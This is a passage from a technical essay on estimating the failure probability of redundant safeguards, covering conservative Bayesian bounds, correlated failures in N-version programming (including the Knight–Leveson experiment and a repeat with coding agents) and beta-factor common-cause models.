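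These arguments are weaker for systems that receive few inputs. Butler and Finelli calculate that if each test takes a tenth of a second, testing would take over a million years for a system that receives ten inputs a second in service, but only 16 days for one that receives one input a month. They also point out that systems that receive inputs less often usually take longer to process each one. At a tenth of a second per test, 300 million tests of a set of checking modules would take just under a year. Judging the answers may be harder, since a person who needed ten seconds for each would have to work for 95 years without a break.

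Ashmore (2014), of Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, wrote *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*. The paper argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, but that doing so is unlikely to be practical in every case.

Other kinds of evidence also have limits. If all n systems that a company has built with its development method have succeeded, and nothing else is known about the method, Littlewood and Strigini put the chance that the next one succeeds at (n + 1)/(n + 2), which is only 11/12 after ten successes. Mathematical proofs about software can be much stronger evidence, but they apply to a formal description of the program and its surroundings, which may not match reality.

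One solution is to require a less strict bound for each safeguard. The Sizewell B reactor, licensed in the early 1990s, had a software-based protection system and a simpler hardware one behind it. British nuclear guidance at the time did not allow claims that safety software fails on fewer than one demand in 10,000. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) reports that the software was originally required to meet this limit of 10⁻⁴, but experts could not agree that the evidence supported it. A review of the whole plant then found that 10⁻³ was enough, partly because a stronger claim could be made for the hardware system. Later tests supported 10⁻³ with high confidence. By the rule of three, showing a bound of 10⁻³ with 95% confidence requires about 3,000 demands without a failure, and a bound of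 10⁻⁴ requires about 30,000.

This approach replaces the problem of establishing each failure rate with the problem of establishing independence, which testing cannot solve either. Butler and Finelli imagine three versions of a program that each fail once in 10,000 hours. The system fails when two versions fail together, which would happen about 3 × 10⁻⁸ times an hour if they were independent. If the true rate were 10⁻⁵ an hour, a year of testing would probably show no joint failures, and engineers who took this as evidence of independence would underestimate the risk by a factor of more than 300.

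### Starting from one belief

According to Bishop and colleagues at City University in London, some of the reasoning at Sizewell B seemed to be that if we are fairly confident the software fails on fewer than one demand in 10,000, we can safely treat one in 1,000 as the true figure. They asked whether this is ever valid, using an early form of conservative Bayesian inference, the worst-case method in Salako and Muhammad's 2025 paper.

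Suppose the assessor is 90% confident that p is below 10⁻³, and can say nothing more, as in an example from Littlewood and Povyakalo's *Conservative bounds for the pfd of a 1-out-of-2 software-based system* (2013). The worst distribution puts the 90% at exactly 10⁻³ and the other 10% at 1, so the average is

0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.1009.

A belief that sounded like "one in a thousand" therefore supports a bound of only about one in ten. In general, if the assessor has doubt x that p is below y, the worst possible average of p is x + y − xy. The doubt is usually much larger than y, so it accounts for most of this average. To treat 10⁻³ as the true figure, an assessor would need 99.91% confidence that p is below 10⁻⁴. For someone who is 99% confident that p is below 10⁻⁵, the worst average is still just over 0.01, about ten times the 10⁻³ target.

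Industrial standards mostly leave this doubt out. Littlewood and Povyakalo note that the 2010 edition of IEC 61508 treats the failure probabilities in its safety integrity levels as if engineers could claim them with certainty.

Clean demands improve matters quickly. A safeguard that always fails cannot pass even one, so after the first clean demand the assessor's 10% can no longer sit at p = 1. Suppose it sits at some other value, z. After n clean demands, Bayes' theorem gives the average as

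[0.9 × y(1 − y)ⁿ + 0.1 × z(1 − z)ⁿ] / [0.9 × (1 − y)ⁿ + 0.1 × (1 − z)ⁿ],

and the analyst chooses the z that makes this as large as possible. A high z would be more dangerous, but a safeguard that bad would probably have failed by now. After ten clean demands the worst z is about 0.095, and after a hundred it is about 0.011. Bishop and colleagues proved that no other distribution compatible with the stated belief gives a higher average. For the belief that p is below 10⁻³, their formula gives the following results.

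| Clean demands | Worst average, 90% confidence | Worst average, 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.101 | 0.0110 |
| 1 | 0.027 | 0.0035 |
| 10 | 0.0047 | 0.0014 |
| 100 | 0.0014 | 0.00104 |
| 1,000 | 0.00104 | 0.001004 |

This result depends mostly on the initial belief. Ten demands without a failure would, on their own, support a 95% upper bound of only 0.26, but combined with that belief they bring the average down to 0.0047. The result is unjustified if the assessor had no good reason for the 90%.

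The worst average never falls below 10⁻³, however long the clean record, because the worst distribution puts the whole 90% at exactly 10⁻³. After a million clean demands, the rule of three gives a bound of 3 × 10⁻⁶, but the worst average is still 10⁻³. The assessor could add a second belief about some much smaller value of p, but people are poor at judging such extreme probabilities.

Bishop and colleagues suggest asking instead how likely the safeguard is to have no faults. An expert may be able to judge this for a simple program with some formal verification. In one of their examples, the assessor is 90% confident that p is below 0.0005, and the safeguard then handles 1,000 demands without failure. The worst-case average of p is 0.00054 if the assessor gives no probability to the safeguard being fault-free, 0.00019 if they give it 50%, and 0.00004 if they give it the full 90%.

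### After a failure

A single failure can make the belief that p is below 10⁻³ with 90% confidence useless. That belief is compatible with a 90% chance that the safeguard is perfect and a 10% chance that p is almost 1. In that worst case, one failure rules out perfection and leaves only the possibility that p is almost 1, so no number of later successes can restore confidence.

The 2025 paper by Salako and Muhammad gives a general solution for an assessor who states several beliefs and has seen failures. To regain confidence after a failure, the assessor must say how likely p is to lie in each of at least three ranges, such as below 10⁻⁶, between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁴, and above 10⁻⁴.

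In Salako and Muhammad's main example, the assessor wants a 99% chance that the next 46 demands all succeed. An ordinary Bayesian who starts by treating every value of p as equally likely needs 4,602 clean demands, or 9,229 demands if one fails. They keep only the probabilities that this starting point gives to the three ranges, and assume the worst within each. This raises the requirement to 46,861 clean demands, or 52,320 with one failure. Across all their examples, an assessor with such limited beliefs needs about five to eleven times as many demands as the ordinary Bayesian.

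Even a worst-case method can be too optimistic if the record of failures leaves out details. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) considers a monitor in a self-driving car that can fail by missing a danger or by raising a false alarm. Until the monitor fails, it makes no difference whether the log records the type of failure. Suppose it fails once after about 900 billion failure-free decisions. An assessor whose log omits the type needs roughly ten billion more failure-free decisions to regain 95% confidence. An assessor who knows the type and can put a minimum on the probability of each type needs about ten trillion. A third, who knows the type but can put a minimum only on the total failure probability, can never regain 95% confidence.

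The third assessor believes the monitor may be a good one that almost never raises false alarms. If the one failure was a false alarm, it is strong evidence against that possibility. The vaguer log doesn't record whether the failure was a false alarm, so the monitor looks better than it should. Salako and Muhammad address this by repeating the calculation for every possible mix of failure types and keeping the lowest confidence.

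### Representative demands

All of these bounds assume that testers draw demands at random from those the safeguard will face in use. Suppose a module misses 0.1% of ordinary dangerous commands and 20% of an unusual kind. If the unusual kind makes up 1% of the tests, the overall miss rate in testing is 0.3%, and the module has a 41% chance of passing 299 tests. If the unusual kind makes up 30% of the dangerous commands in service, the module misses about 6% of them, six times the bound of 0.01. If somebody deliberately sends only the unusual kind, the module misses 20%. More tests with the original mix would only measure the 0.3% more precisely.

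Testers who know how often each kind of situation occurs in service can test each kind separately and weight the results by those frequencies. *CUBICS* (2026) applies this idea to machine-learning components, with a separate failure probability for each situation. The weights need the same scrutiny as the tests, and they go out of date when the frequencies change. Littlewood and Strigini warn that engineers have no general way to predict a program's reliability in one environment from tests in another.

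Very similar tests also provide less evidence. If 299 tests consist of about 30 groups of near-copies, and the module always passes or fails a whole group together, the tests provide only about as much evidence as 30 separate ones. The bound is then about 0.095 instead of 0.01. In service, long stretches of easy conditions have the same effect. Salako and Muhammad model an assessor who thinks results may be correlated in this way. As the failure-free record lengthens, the worst-case confidence rises at first but eventually falls back towards zero, because a very long record starts to suggest that conditions have been so easy that even a poor monitor could have produced it.

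Salako, Strigini and Zhao note in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety* that "proven in use" and similar concepts come up in the approval of many kinds of critical system. When conditions change, engineers often either keep all the old evidence or discard it all. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) work out how much credit the old evidence deserves in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*.

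In one example, a self-driving car has driven in a city in winter and will now drive there in summer. The assessor is 80% confident that the car fails in no more than one driving scenario in 10,000 in either season, and 90% confident that it is no more likely to fail in summer than in winter. After 200 summer scenarios without a failure, the assessor can be at least 84.4% confident that the summer failure probability is below one in 1,000. Adding 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios raises this to 89.9%, about as much as 120 more in summer would. Further winter driving adds little because it cannot remove the doubt about whether the car is at least as safe in summer.

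### An unchanged system

A bound applies only to the tested version. After an update, 299 clean tests of the old version provide little evidence about the new one unless there is a separate reason to think the update did no harm. Even a repair can introduce a new fault, and Littlewood and Strigini point out that there is no limit to how much worse it could make a program. They think the only way to become highly confident in the repaired version is to run it for a long time without a failure. Owners who update a checking module every month need to be able to repeat the tests every month or rely on a bound weak enough to still hold after each update.

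The same is true of parts of the system that the testers don't consider part of the module, such as its settings or the software that passes commands to it. If an operator changes the threshold at which the module blocks a command, the old count of misses no longer applies.

### Recognising a failure

Finally, testers need to know when the safeguard has failed. Software engineers call whatever decides this an oracle, which may be a person, a second program or a known correct answer. If the oracle misses a random half of the failures, the lowest bound that 299 apparently clean tests can support is 0.02. If it misses nine in ten, the bound rises to 0.1.

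An oracle that overlooks the same dangerous commands as the module is worse. If neither the module nor the people who label the test commands recognise a certain kind of command as dangerous, every test of that kind looks like a success. The module could miss that kind every time, and no number of tests labelled this way would reveal it.

When the monitor in a self-driving car makes it brake and no accident follows, even a careful observer may be unable to tell whether the monitor succeeded by preventing an accident or failed by braking unnecessarily. Salako and Muhammad describe how engineers use simulation to reconstruct what would have happened without the intervention. The answer then depends on the simulation's accuracy, and their bounds do not account for errors in it.

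## What independence means and why separately built safeguards fail together

Multiplying the upper bounds on the modules' failure probabilities gives an upper bound for the system only if the modules fail independently, meaning that one module's failure on a demand doesn't change the others' chances of failing on it.

Suppose each of two safeguards misses 1% of dangerous commands. If they are independent, one dangerous command in 10,000 gets past both. If the second misses 10% of the commands that got past the first, one in 1,000 gets past both, even though each safeguard misses 1% overall. With three or more safeguards, each one's failure probability has to stay the same whatever combination of the others has failed, and independence between every pair doesn't guarantee this.

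Without independence, a system may be no better than its best safeguard. Littlewood and Povyakalo place the possibilities for two safeguards on a line. At one end they never fail together, and at the other the second safeguard adds nothing because it fails whenever the better one does. Independence is a single point in between. If two safeguards each fail 1% of the time, the probability that both fail can be anything from 0 to 0.01, and it is 0.0001 if they are independent. Littlewood and Povyakalo think an assessor might reasonably be 90% sure that two safeguards are no worse than independent, but not that they are exactly independent.

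### Separate development and separate failures

Engineers often call safeguards independent because they were built separately. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, distinguish this loose sense from the statistical one. Two teams that never communicate have worked independently in the everyday sense, but their programs may still fail on the same demands. The hope is that different people and methods will produce programs that fail on different demands, but both teams may make the same mistake, and even programs with different mistakes can fail on the same demand.

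Separate hardware doesn't prove that two safeguards are independent either. A second computer running the same program protects against a broken chip, but any fault in the program exists in both copies. The copies still don't always fail together. Littlewood and colleagues cite one set of records from Tandem's fault-tolerant computers in which a second copy of the same software kept the system running through 82% of software failures. Many of those failures happened only when a computer was in a particular internal state, and the two computers were rarely in the same state. The way two safeguards are built is therefore evidence about how often they fail together, but engineers still have to find out the actual rate.

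A fire or a power cut can disable separate machines at once, but safeguards can fail together even without a physical cause.

### Hard demands

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, gave a simple explanation of why separately built programs fail together. In their model, a very large number of teams each write a program for the same job, and θ(x) is the fraction of those programs that fail on demand x. Later writers call θ(x) the difficulty of the demand. It is 0 if every program handles the demand correctly and 1 if all of them fail.

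Now pick two of the programs at random. On a particular demand x, both fail with probability θ(x) × θ(x), because the choice of one program has no effect on the choice of the other. For any single demand, then, their failures are independent. But nobody knows which demand will come next, so we have to average over all of them, weighting each by how often it occurs. Writing E for this average,

P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ).

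The first term is the square of the average failure probability, which is the probability that both programs would fail if their failures were independent. The second is the variance of the difficulty, which measures how much difficulty differs between demands. A variance is never negative, and this one is zero only if all demands that occur are equally difficult. Otherwise, the two programs fail together more often than independence predicts, even if they were built separately. When the first program fails, the demand is probably a hard one, so the second program is more likely to fail too.

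Eckhardt and Lee compare this to tossing two coins under one of two conditions, chosen at random. Each coin lands tails with probability 0.4 under the first condition and 0.6 under the second. Overall, each coin lands tails half the time, but both land tails with probability 0.5 × 0.4² + 0.5 × 0.6² = 0.26, slightly more than the 0.25 expected if the tosses were independent. The effect can be much larger when failures are rare and concentrated on a few demands. In an invented example from Littlewood and colleagues, 99% of demands are trivial and each of the rest causes between 10% and 70% of programs to fail. A randomly chosen program fails on only 0.58% of demands, but if it fails, a second program has a 64% chance of failing on the same demand.

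Suppose that 1% of dangerous commands are hard and that each of the four checking modules misses half of them. To keep its average miss rate at 0.01, each module must miss about 0.5% of the other commands. All four miss a hard command with probability 0.5⁴, or 0.0625, so they fail together on hard commands in about 6 of every 10,000 dangerous commands. The easier commands add less than one in a billion. If the modules' failures were independent, all four would fail together only once in 100 million dangerous commands. At 100 dangerous commands a year, the shared difficulty means one catastrophe about every 16 years instead of one in a million years.

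| Modules | Joint failure probability if independent | With 1% hard commands |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁻² | 10⁻² |
| 2 | 10⁻⁴ | 2.5 × 10⁻³ |
| 4 | 10⁻⁸ | 6.3 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 8 | 10⁻¹⁶ | 3.9 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 20 | 10⁻⁴⁰ | 9.5 × 10⁻⁹ |

After the first few modules, each new one only halves the risk because it misses half of the hard commands, so the system needs about 20 modules instead of four. If every module always missed the hard commands, no number of modules would bring the joint failure probability below 1%.

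Testers can detect dependence this strong by sending the same commands to all four modules. With dependence this strong, about one command in 1,600 would get past all of them, so 4,800 commands without a joint miss would rule it out with 95% confidence. But confirming a joint failure probability of 10⁻⁸ would take 300 million commands, and separate testing was supposed to avoid a test that large. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, judge the subjective arguments for independence too weak for testers to assume it as an axiom.

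Eckhardt and Lee's main example is milder. No input makes more than 10% of programs fail, and the average program fails on two inputs in 10,000. With majority voting, the system needs 17 programs to get its failure probability below 10⁻⁹, whereas five would do if the programs failed independently. If one correct program were enough, the system would need five programs instead of three to meet the same target. The number of extra safeguards needed because of dependence therefore varies a great deal with how hard the hardest inputs are, and also with how the designer combines the safeguards.

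Assessors can seldom measure θ, because they would need to run many separately written programs on each demand. Littlewood and colleagues suggest a coarser method. Testers divide the demands into classes, measure each safeguard's failure probability in each class, and multiply the probabilities within each class. They then average the products, weighting each class by how often it occurs. For the four modules, testers who could recognise the hard commands would get 6.25 × 10⁻⁴ instead of 10⁻⁸. Littlewood and colleagues say the owners should not claim a failure probability lower than this result, because difficulty probably also varies within each class, which would make the true figure higher.

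These results are averages over programs that might have been written. A particular pair may do much better or worse than average, and some pairs may never both fail on the same demand.

### Deliberately different methods

Eckhardt and Lee assumed that all the programs come from the same population. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, considered what happens when managers make the teams use different methods, such as different programming languages or ways of testing. Engineers call this forced diversity. A demand that is hard for people using method A may be easy for people using method B, so each method has its own difficulty function, and

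P(both fail) = E[θ_A] × E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B).

The covariance is positive if demands that are hard for one method tend to be hard for the other, and negative if they tend to be easy for the other. If it is negative, the two methods are less likely to fail together than if they were independent.

Suppose there are two equally common kinds of dangerous command. Method A produces modules that miss 1.8% of the first kind and 0.2% of the second, and method B does the reverse, so every module misses 1% of dangerous commands on average. Two A modules both miss a command with probability (0.018² + 0.002²)/2, or 1.64 × 10⁻⁴, which is higher than the 10⁻⁴ that independence would give. An A module and a B module both miss with probability 0.018 × 0.002, or 3.6 × 10⁻⁵, which is below 10⁻⁴. With four A modules, the joint failure probability is 5.2 × 10⁻⁸, above the target of 10⁻⁸. With two of each,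 it is 1.3 × 10⁻⁹.

Littlewood and Miller proved that when several methods are equally good and one working safeguard is enough, it is best to spread the safeguards as evenly as possible across all the methods. With five safeguards and methods A, B and C, for example, AABBC is better than AAABC. Littlewood's *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures* extended the reasoning to hardware, where the chance of failure varies with operating conditions instead of with the difficulty of a programming task.

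Even when the covariance is positive, a mixed pair fails together no more often than the average of an AA pair and a BB pair, because 2 × θ_A × θ_B never exceeds θ_A² + θ_B². But if B is much worse than A, the AA pair can be the better choice. There is no accepted way to show in advance that the covariance for a real system will be negative. According to Littlewood and colleagues, Littlewood and Miller found a negative correlation in data from an experiment in which researchers had planted errors in programs, but the case was rather contrived. In data from the best-known experiment with ordinary programs, the correlation was positive.

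### The Knight–Leveson experiment

In N-version programming, several people or teams write the same program separately, and a computer runs all the versions and takes the majority answer. Its supporters had argued that the versions would rarely fail together. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether the versions' failures are independent.

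Knight and Leveson had 27 students each write a Pascal program for a simple anti-missile system, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine. The program receives simulated radar echoes, checks 15 conditions, such as whether certain points fit inside a circle of a given size, and decides whether to launch an interceptor. The students could consult any reference book but could not discuss the project with each other. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, because using the same set for every program might have removed the same faults from all of them.

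They then ran every program on the same million random inputs and compared its 241 output values for each input with those of a reference program. A single wrong value counted as a failure. Knight and Leveson estimated that a million inputs, each representing an unusual radar event, corresponded to about 20 years of use.

Most of the programs were very good. Six never failed, the average program failed on 0.07% of inputs, and the worst failed on just under 1%. To test independence, Knight and Leveson took each program's observed failure rate pᵢ and calculated the probability that no program fails on a given input,

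P₀ = (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − p₂₇).

They calculated the probability P₁ that exactly one program fails in a similar way. The probability that two or more fail together is then 1 − P₀ − P₁. With the programs' failure rates, this predicts fewer than 130 coincident failures in a million inputs, but they observed 1,255. The excess was about 100 standard deviations (z = 100.51), when 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence with 99% confidence. On two inputs, eight of the 27 programs failed together.

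In Knight and Leveson's preliminary analysis, every fault that several programs shared appeared at both universities, so the students' similar training at one university doesn't explain the shared faults. Four programs compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives the same answer in exact arithmetic but not with limited precision. More than one student checked whether three points lie on a straight line by testing for an angle of zero and forgot that the angle can also be 180 degrees. This mistake caused 231 failures in one program and 37 in another, and the first program failed every time the second did. About half of all the faults involved two or more programs.

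The important measure for safeguards is how often all members of a group fail together. The published counts are detailed enough to calculate this for every group of two, three or four programs.

| Programs in the group | Average joint failure probability | If independent | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 7.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 1 |
| 2 | 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.6 × 10⁻⁷ | 36 |
| 3 | 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 7,100 |
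| 4 | 9.4 × 10⁻⁸ | 5.7 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 1.6 million |

On average, all four programs in a group fail together about 7,500 times less often than a single program fails, but 1.6 million times more often than independence would predict. Extra programs are therefore well worth having in this experiment, but an engineer who multiplied their individual failure probabilities would underestimate the chance of joint failure by a factor that grows with every program added. Groups also differed widely. Littlewood and colleagues note that some groups of three with majority voting were considerably less reliable than some single programs.

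### Objections and replies

The strongest criticism came from Algirdas Avizienis of the University of California, Los Angeles, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and his former students John Kelly, Michael Lyu and Mark Joseph. Knight and Leveson answered these critics in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, nearly five years after first presenting their results.

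Avizienis suspected that a more rigorous development process would have removed most of the faults before the programs entered the experiment. Joseph added that 200 acceptance tests were far too few. Knight and Leveson replied that the students had already tested their own programs, and that the programs' average failure rate of 0.07% was much lower than the only published rate from the UCLA experiments, 27%. They acknowledge that this comparison may be unfair because the UCLA test inputs may have been unusually difficult. They also cite a study by Shimeall and Leveson in which extensive testing was unlikely to find the faults behind coincident failures. One possible reason is that testers overlook the same awkward cases as programmers.

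In a later UCLA study of programs in six languages, the critics found only one pair of identical faults among the 82 that the teams removed before acceptance. But different faults can make programs fail on the same input, so counting identical faults doesn't show whether the programs fail independently. Knight and Leveson found no sign that the UCLA researchers had tested for independence, and they doubted that the programs were very diverse. The UCLA specification was 64 pages long and prescribed many of the algorithms, while Knight and Leveson's was six pages long and described only what the program had to do.

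Joseph's objection to the definition of failure is stronger for some systems than for others. If two of three programs give different wrong answers, the voter can detect the disagreement, so Joseph did not count this as a complete failure. Knight and Leveson replied that a system which cannot produce an answer has still failed. That is true of an aircraft that needs continuous control, but a railway can stop its trains. Their original paper describes a Swedish signalling system that turns the lights red whenever its two programs disagree. The danger in such a system is that both programs make the same unsafe decision.

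A larger NASA project supported Knight and Leveson's main finding. Four universities, with Kelly among the researchers, produced 20 versions of another program, and Eckhardt and colleagues published the results in *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*. Knight and Leveson report that the average program failed on 0.6% of inputs and the average group of three on 0.02%, and that the failures were again not independent. From their own experiment, they concluded only that independence did not hold for one small program, not that extra versions are useless.

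### Programs written by AI agents

Writing several versions of a program used to cost several times as much as writing one, so the method was used mostly in safety-critical industries. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that language models have made extra versions much cheaper and that people have started experimenting with the method again.

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the Knight–Leveson experiment with AI systems in place of the students. They used the original specification and 69 combinations of coding tool, model and programming language, with 23 models from several companies. Of the 69 attempts, 48 produced a program that passed 200 acceptance tests. They then ran these 48 programs on a million random inputs.

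More than half of the programs, 27, never failed. But two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if failures had been independent (z = 29.2). The gap was wider among programs written in the same language. The 13 Pascal programs had 419 coincident failures, compared with fewer than three expected under independence.

Most of the faulty programs made the same geometrical mistake. Two of the conditions require the program to find the smallest circle that contains three points, but many programs instead calculated the circle that passes through all three. The two circles differ when the points form an obtuse triangle, because the smallest circle then has the longest side as its diameter and the third point lies inside it. Changing the coding tool or the language often made no difference. Among pairs of faulty programs from different coding tools, 87 of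 158 failed on exactly the same inputs. The models' overlapping training data may be part of the reason.

Ron and colleagues nevertheless call their results the strongest evidence so far that the method is useful with coding agents. When they formed every possible group of three and took a majority vote, average failures fell from 387 per program to 131 per group. Most of that improvement came from outvoting a single bad program, which failed 10,469 times and accounts for more than half of all the failures. The other 47 programs average about 173 failures each, so the gain from voting looks much smaller when the bad program is excluded. Voting removes mistakes that only one program makes, but it does almost nothing when two of the three share a mistake. About 68% of the groups never failed, while the rest failed on about 416 inputs on average, roughly as often as a typical faulty program.

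### Shared ignorance

Safeguards can also be dependent because of what their owners don't know. Suppose all dangerous commands are equally difficult, and four modules fail independently with the same probability p. The owners are 90% sure that p is 10⁻³, but think there is a 10% chance that it is 0.1, perhaps because all four makers relied on the same doubtful test data. Their average value for p is

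0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0109,

and 0.0109⁴ is about 1.4 × 10⁻⁸. But the modules are either all good or all bad, so the owners should average p⁴ instead:

0.9 × (10⁻³)⁴ + 0.1 × (0.1)⁴ ≈ 10⁻⁵.

This is about 700 times higher. Almost all of it comes from the 10% chance that the modules are bad, in which case they all fail together once in 10,000 demands. Each extra module cuts the average only tenfold, so reaching 10⁻⁸ takes seven modules in total.

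The mathematics is the same as for hard demands, except that the failure probability varies between the possibilities the owners are considering instead of between demands. Further testing can show which possibility is true, whereas it can't make a hard command easier. If p were 0.1, a module would have less than a one in 30,000 chance of passing 100 representative tests. If one module passes them, the chance that p is 0.1 falls from 10% to about 3 in a million, and the average joint failure probability for all four falls to about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰. The new tests must not have the same weakness as the old ones. If every test set is missing the same unrecognised kind of command, more tests from those sets will make the owners unjustifiably more confident in all four modules.

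*Reasoning about the Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2009) calls the two sources of dependence uncertainty "in the world" and uncertainty "about the world". The first is uncertainty about which demand will come next and whether a safeguard will fail on it, and it remains even when the failure probabilities are known. The second is uncertainty about the failure probabilities themselves.

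Littlewood and Rushby can remove the first source for one kind of system. Their idea came from the Sizewell B reactor, whose backup protection system was simple enough that it might have no design faults. Let p_A be the probability that the complex main system fails on a random demand, and let p_B be the probability that the simple backup is imperfect, meaning it contains at least one fault that could make it fail. They assume the worst, that an imperfect backup fails whenever the main system does, so the two fail together only if the main system fails and the backup is imperfect. Whether the backup has a fault doesn't depend on which demand arrives, so for known values of p_A and p_B the probability that both fail is at most p_A × p_B, without any assumption about hard demands. If the main system fails once in 1,000 demands and the backup has a 1% chance of being imperfect, the bound is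 10⁻⁵.

The assessor's uncertainty about p_A and p_B can still connect them. If the engineers misunderstood what the reactor needs, both systems may be wrong. Littlewood and Rushby put all such doubts into one probability, C, and assume that in this case both systems fail on every demand. The probability of failure is then at most

C + (1 − C) × P_A × P_B,

where P_A and P_B are the assessor's average values for p_A and p_B if there is no such shared mistake. With C at one in 10,000 and the earlier figures for the two systems, the total is about 1.1 × 10⁻⁴. The shared doubt accounts for about nine-tenths of this, so even a perfect backup would reduce the bound only to 10⁻⁴.

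## Failures with a cause common to all safeguards

The shared mistake in Littlewood and Rushby's model limits how safe two systems can be together, however good the second one is. Shared physical causes can impose the same kind of limit. If four checking modules run on one power supply and it fails, all four stop, and a fifth module on the same supply would stop too. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when several safeguards fail through one shared cause, at the same time or close together. A hard demand makes every module more likely to fail but leaves each some chance of catching it, whereas modules without power have no chance.

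### How one cause reaches several safeguards

*Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems* (Hauge, Hoem and colleagues, 2015) studies safety equipment in the Norwegian oil and gas industry. It distinguishes the root cause of a failure from the coupling factor, which is whatever exposes several components to that cause. For example, sand in a pipe is a root cause, and it becomes a common cause when two similar valves sit in the same pipe and the sand wears out both.

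Safeguards can share a power source, a location, a maintenance routine, a specification or an environment. On one installation, several emergency valves closed too slowly during a fire. All of them took hydraulic power from a single unit, and a recent overhaul of that unit had probably left air in the lines. One technician can miscalibrate every level sensor on a tank, and sea spray can reach a whole group of flame detectors. A fire in one room can destroy all the equipment there. If a specification omits a type of dangerous command, every module built to it may let those commands through, even if the modules come from different makers.

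Some of these causes are visible on a drawing. Hauge and colleagues say that engineers should ideally include a shared part, such as the hydraulic unit, in the calculation as a separate item with its own failure probability. The models below are mainly for shared causes that nobody can list individually.

### The beta-factor model

The simplest model divides each safeguard's failures into two kinds. A fraction β (beta) come from causes that strike every safeguard at once, and the rest are independent. If each of n safeguards fails on a fraction u of demands, a common cause defeats all of them on βu of demands, and independent failures coincide on ((1 − β)u)ⁿ. The probability that all n fail is therefore about

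βu + ((1 − β)u)ⁿ.

Adding safeguards shrinks only the second term. The first term, βu, is a floor under the risk.

For the four modules with u = 0.01, suppose β is 5%. The floor is 0.05 × 0.01, or 5 in 10,000, and the independent term adds less than one in 100 million. The risk is therefore 50,000 times the target of 10⁻⁸ per demand. At 100 dangerous commands a year, the owners should expect a catastrophe about every 20 years instead of one every million years.

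| β | Two modules | Three modules | Four modules | Floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁸ | 0 |
| One in a million | 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.0 × 10⁻⁸ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 0.5% | 1.5 × 10⁻⁴ | 5.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 5.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 5.0 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 5% | 5.9 × 10⁻⁴ | 5.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 5.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 5.0 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 15% | 1.6 × 10⁻³ | 1.5 × 10⁻³ | 1.5 × 10⁻³ | 1.5 × 10⁻³ |

With β at 5%, the second module removes 99% of the risk that extra modules can ever remove. After that, the owners gain more by reducing β or improving the modules than by adding more of them. Improving the modules helps only if it reduces failures from shared causes. If the makers halve each module's independent failures and change nothing else, βu does not change and β nearly doubles.

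To meet the target of 10⁻⁸, β, the fraction of module failures shared by all the modules, would have to be about one in a million. Even then the owners would need a fifth module, because four independent ones met the target with no margin for shared failures. By the rule of three, showing from failure records that β is that low would take about three million module failures, none of them shared.

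### How engineers choose beta

IEC 61508 has a checklist of about 40 yes-or-no questions on topics such as separation, diversity, staff training and environmental testing. Each "yes" earns points, and a table converts the total into a value of β. According to Hauge and colleagues, this value is between 0.5% and 5% for the logic units that make decisions, and between 1% and 10% for sensors and for final elements such as valves. An older method, published by Humphreys in 1987, allowed values from 0.01% to 30%, but even 0.01% is a hundred times too high for the four-module target.

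The points come largely from expert judgement. In a related checklist, *Scoring Criteria for BETAPLUS Common Cause Model*, one of the two scoring columns gives programmable channels up to 85 points if they are on separate circuit boards and up to 95 if they are in separate rooms or buildings. That ten-point difference seems small if fire is the main concern. Hauge and colleagues also find the IEC checklist insensitive, because engineers must usually improve several answers before β changes.

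Hauge and colleagues compared the usual values with operating experience. They reviewed about 12,000 maintenance notifications with staff from six installations and identified the dangerous failures that had stayed hidden until a test or a real demand. They then counted how many of these failures belonged to a common-cause event. The last column of the table gives the values from a 2013 industry handbook.

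| Equipment | Hidden dangerous failures | In common-cause events | New β | Earlier β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown valves | 279 | 68 | 12% | 5% |
| Blowdown valves | 73 | 17 | 12% | 5% |
| Fire dampers | 44 | 23 | 20% | 5% |
| Pressure safety valves | 148 | 32 | 11% | 5% |
| Gas detectors | 74 | 20 | 15% | 7% |
| Fire detectors | 65 | 19 | 15% | 7% |
| Process sensors | 112 | 32 | 15% | 6% |

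The new values are two to four times the old ones, so earlier calculations for redundant equipment were probably too optimistic by about the same factor. The new values are rough, though. Among the level sensors, 13 of 54 failures (24%) belonged to three common-cause events. One event disabled nine sensors and the others disabled two each. Counting each event as if it had disabled only two sensors gives 6/47, or 13%, and a third method gives 18%. Some installations had no common-cause events for certain equipment.

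The study may overstate β for a real set of safeguards because it also counted similar components that failed together even when they did not protect against the same hazard. Because it compared only similar components, it can't show how much lower β would be for safeguards deliberately designed to differ.

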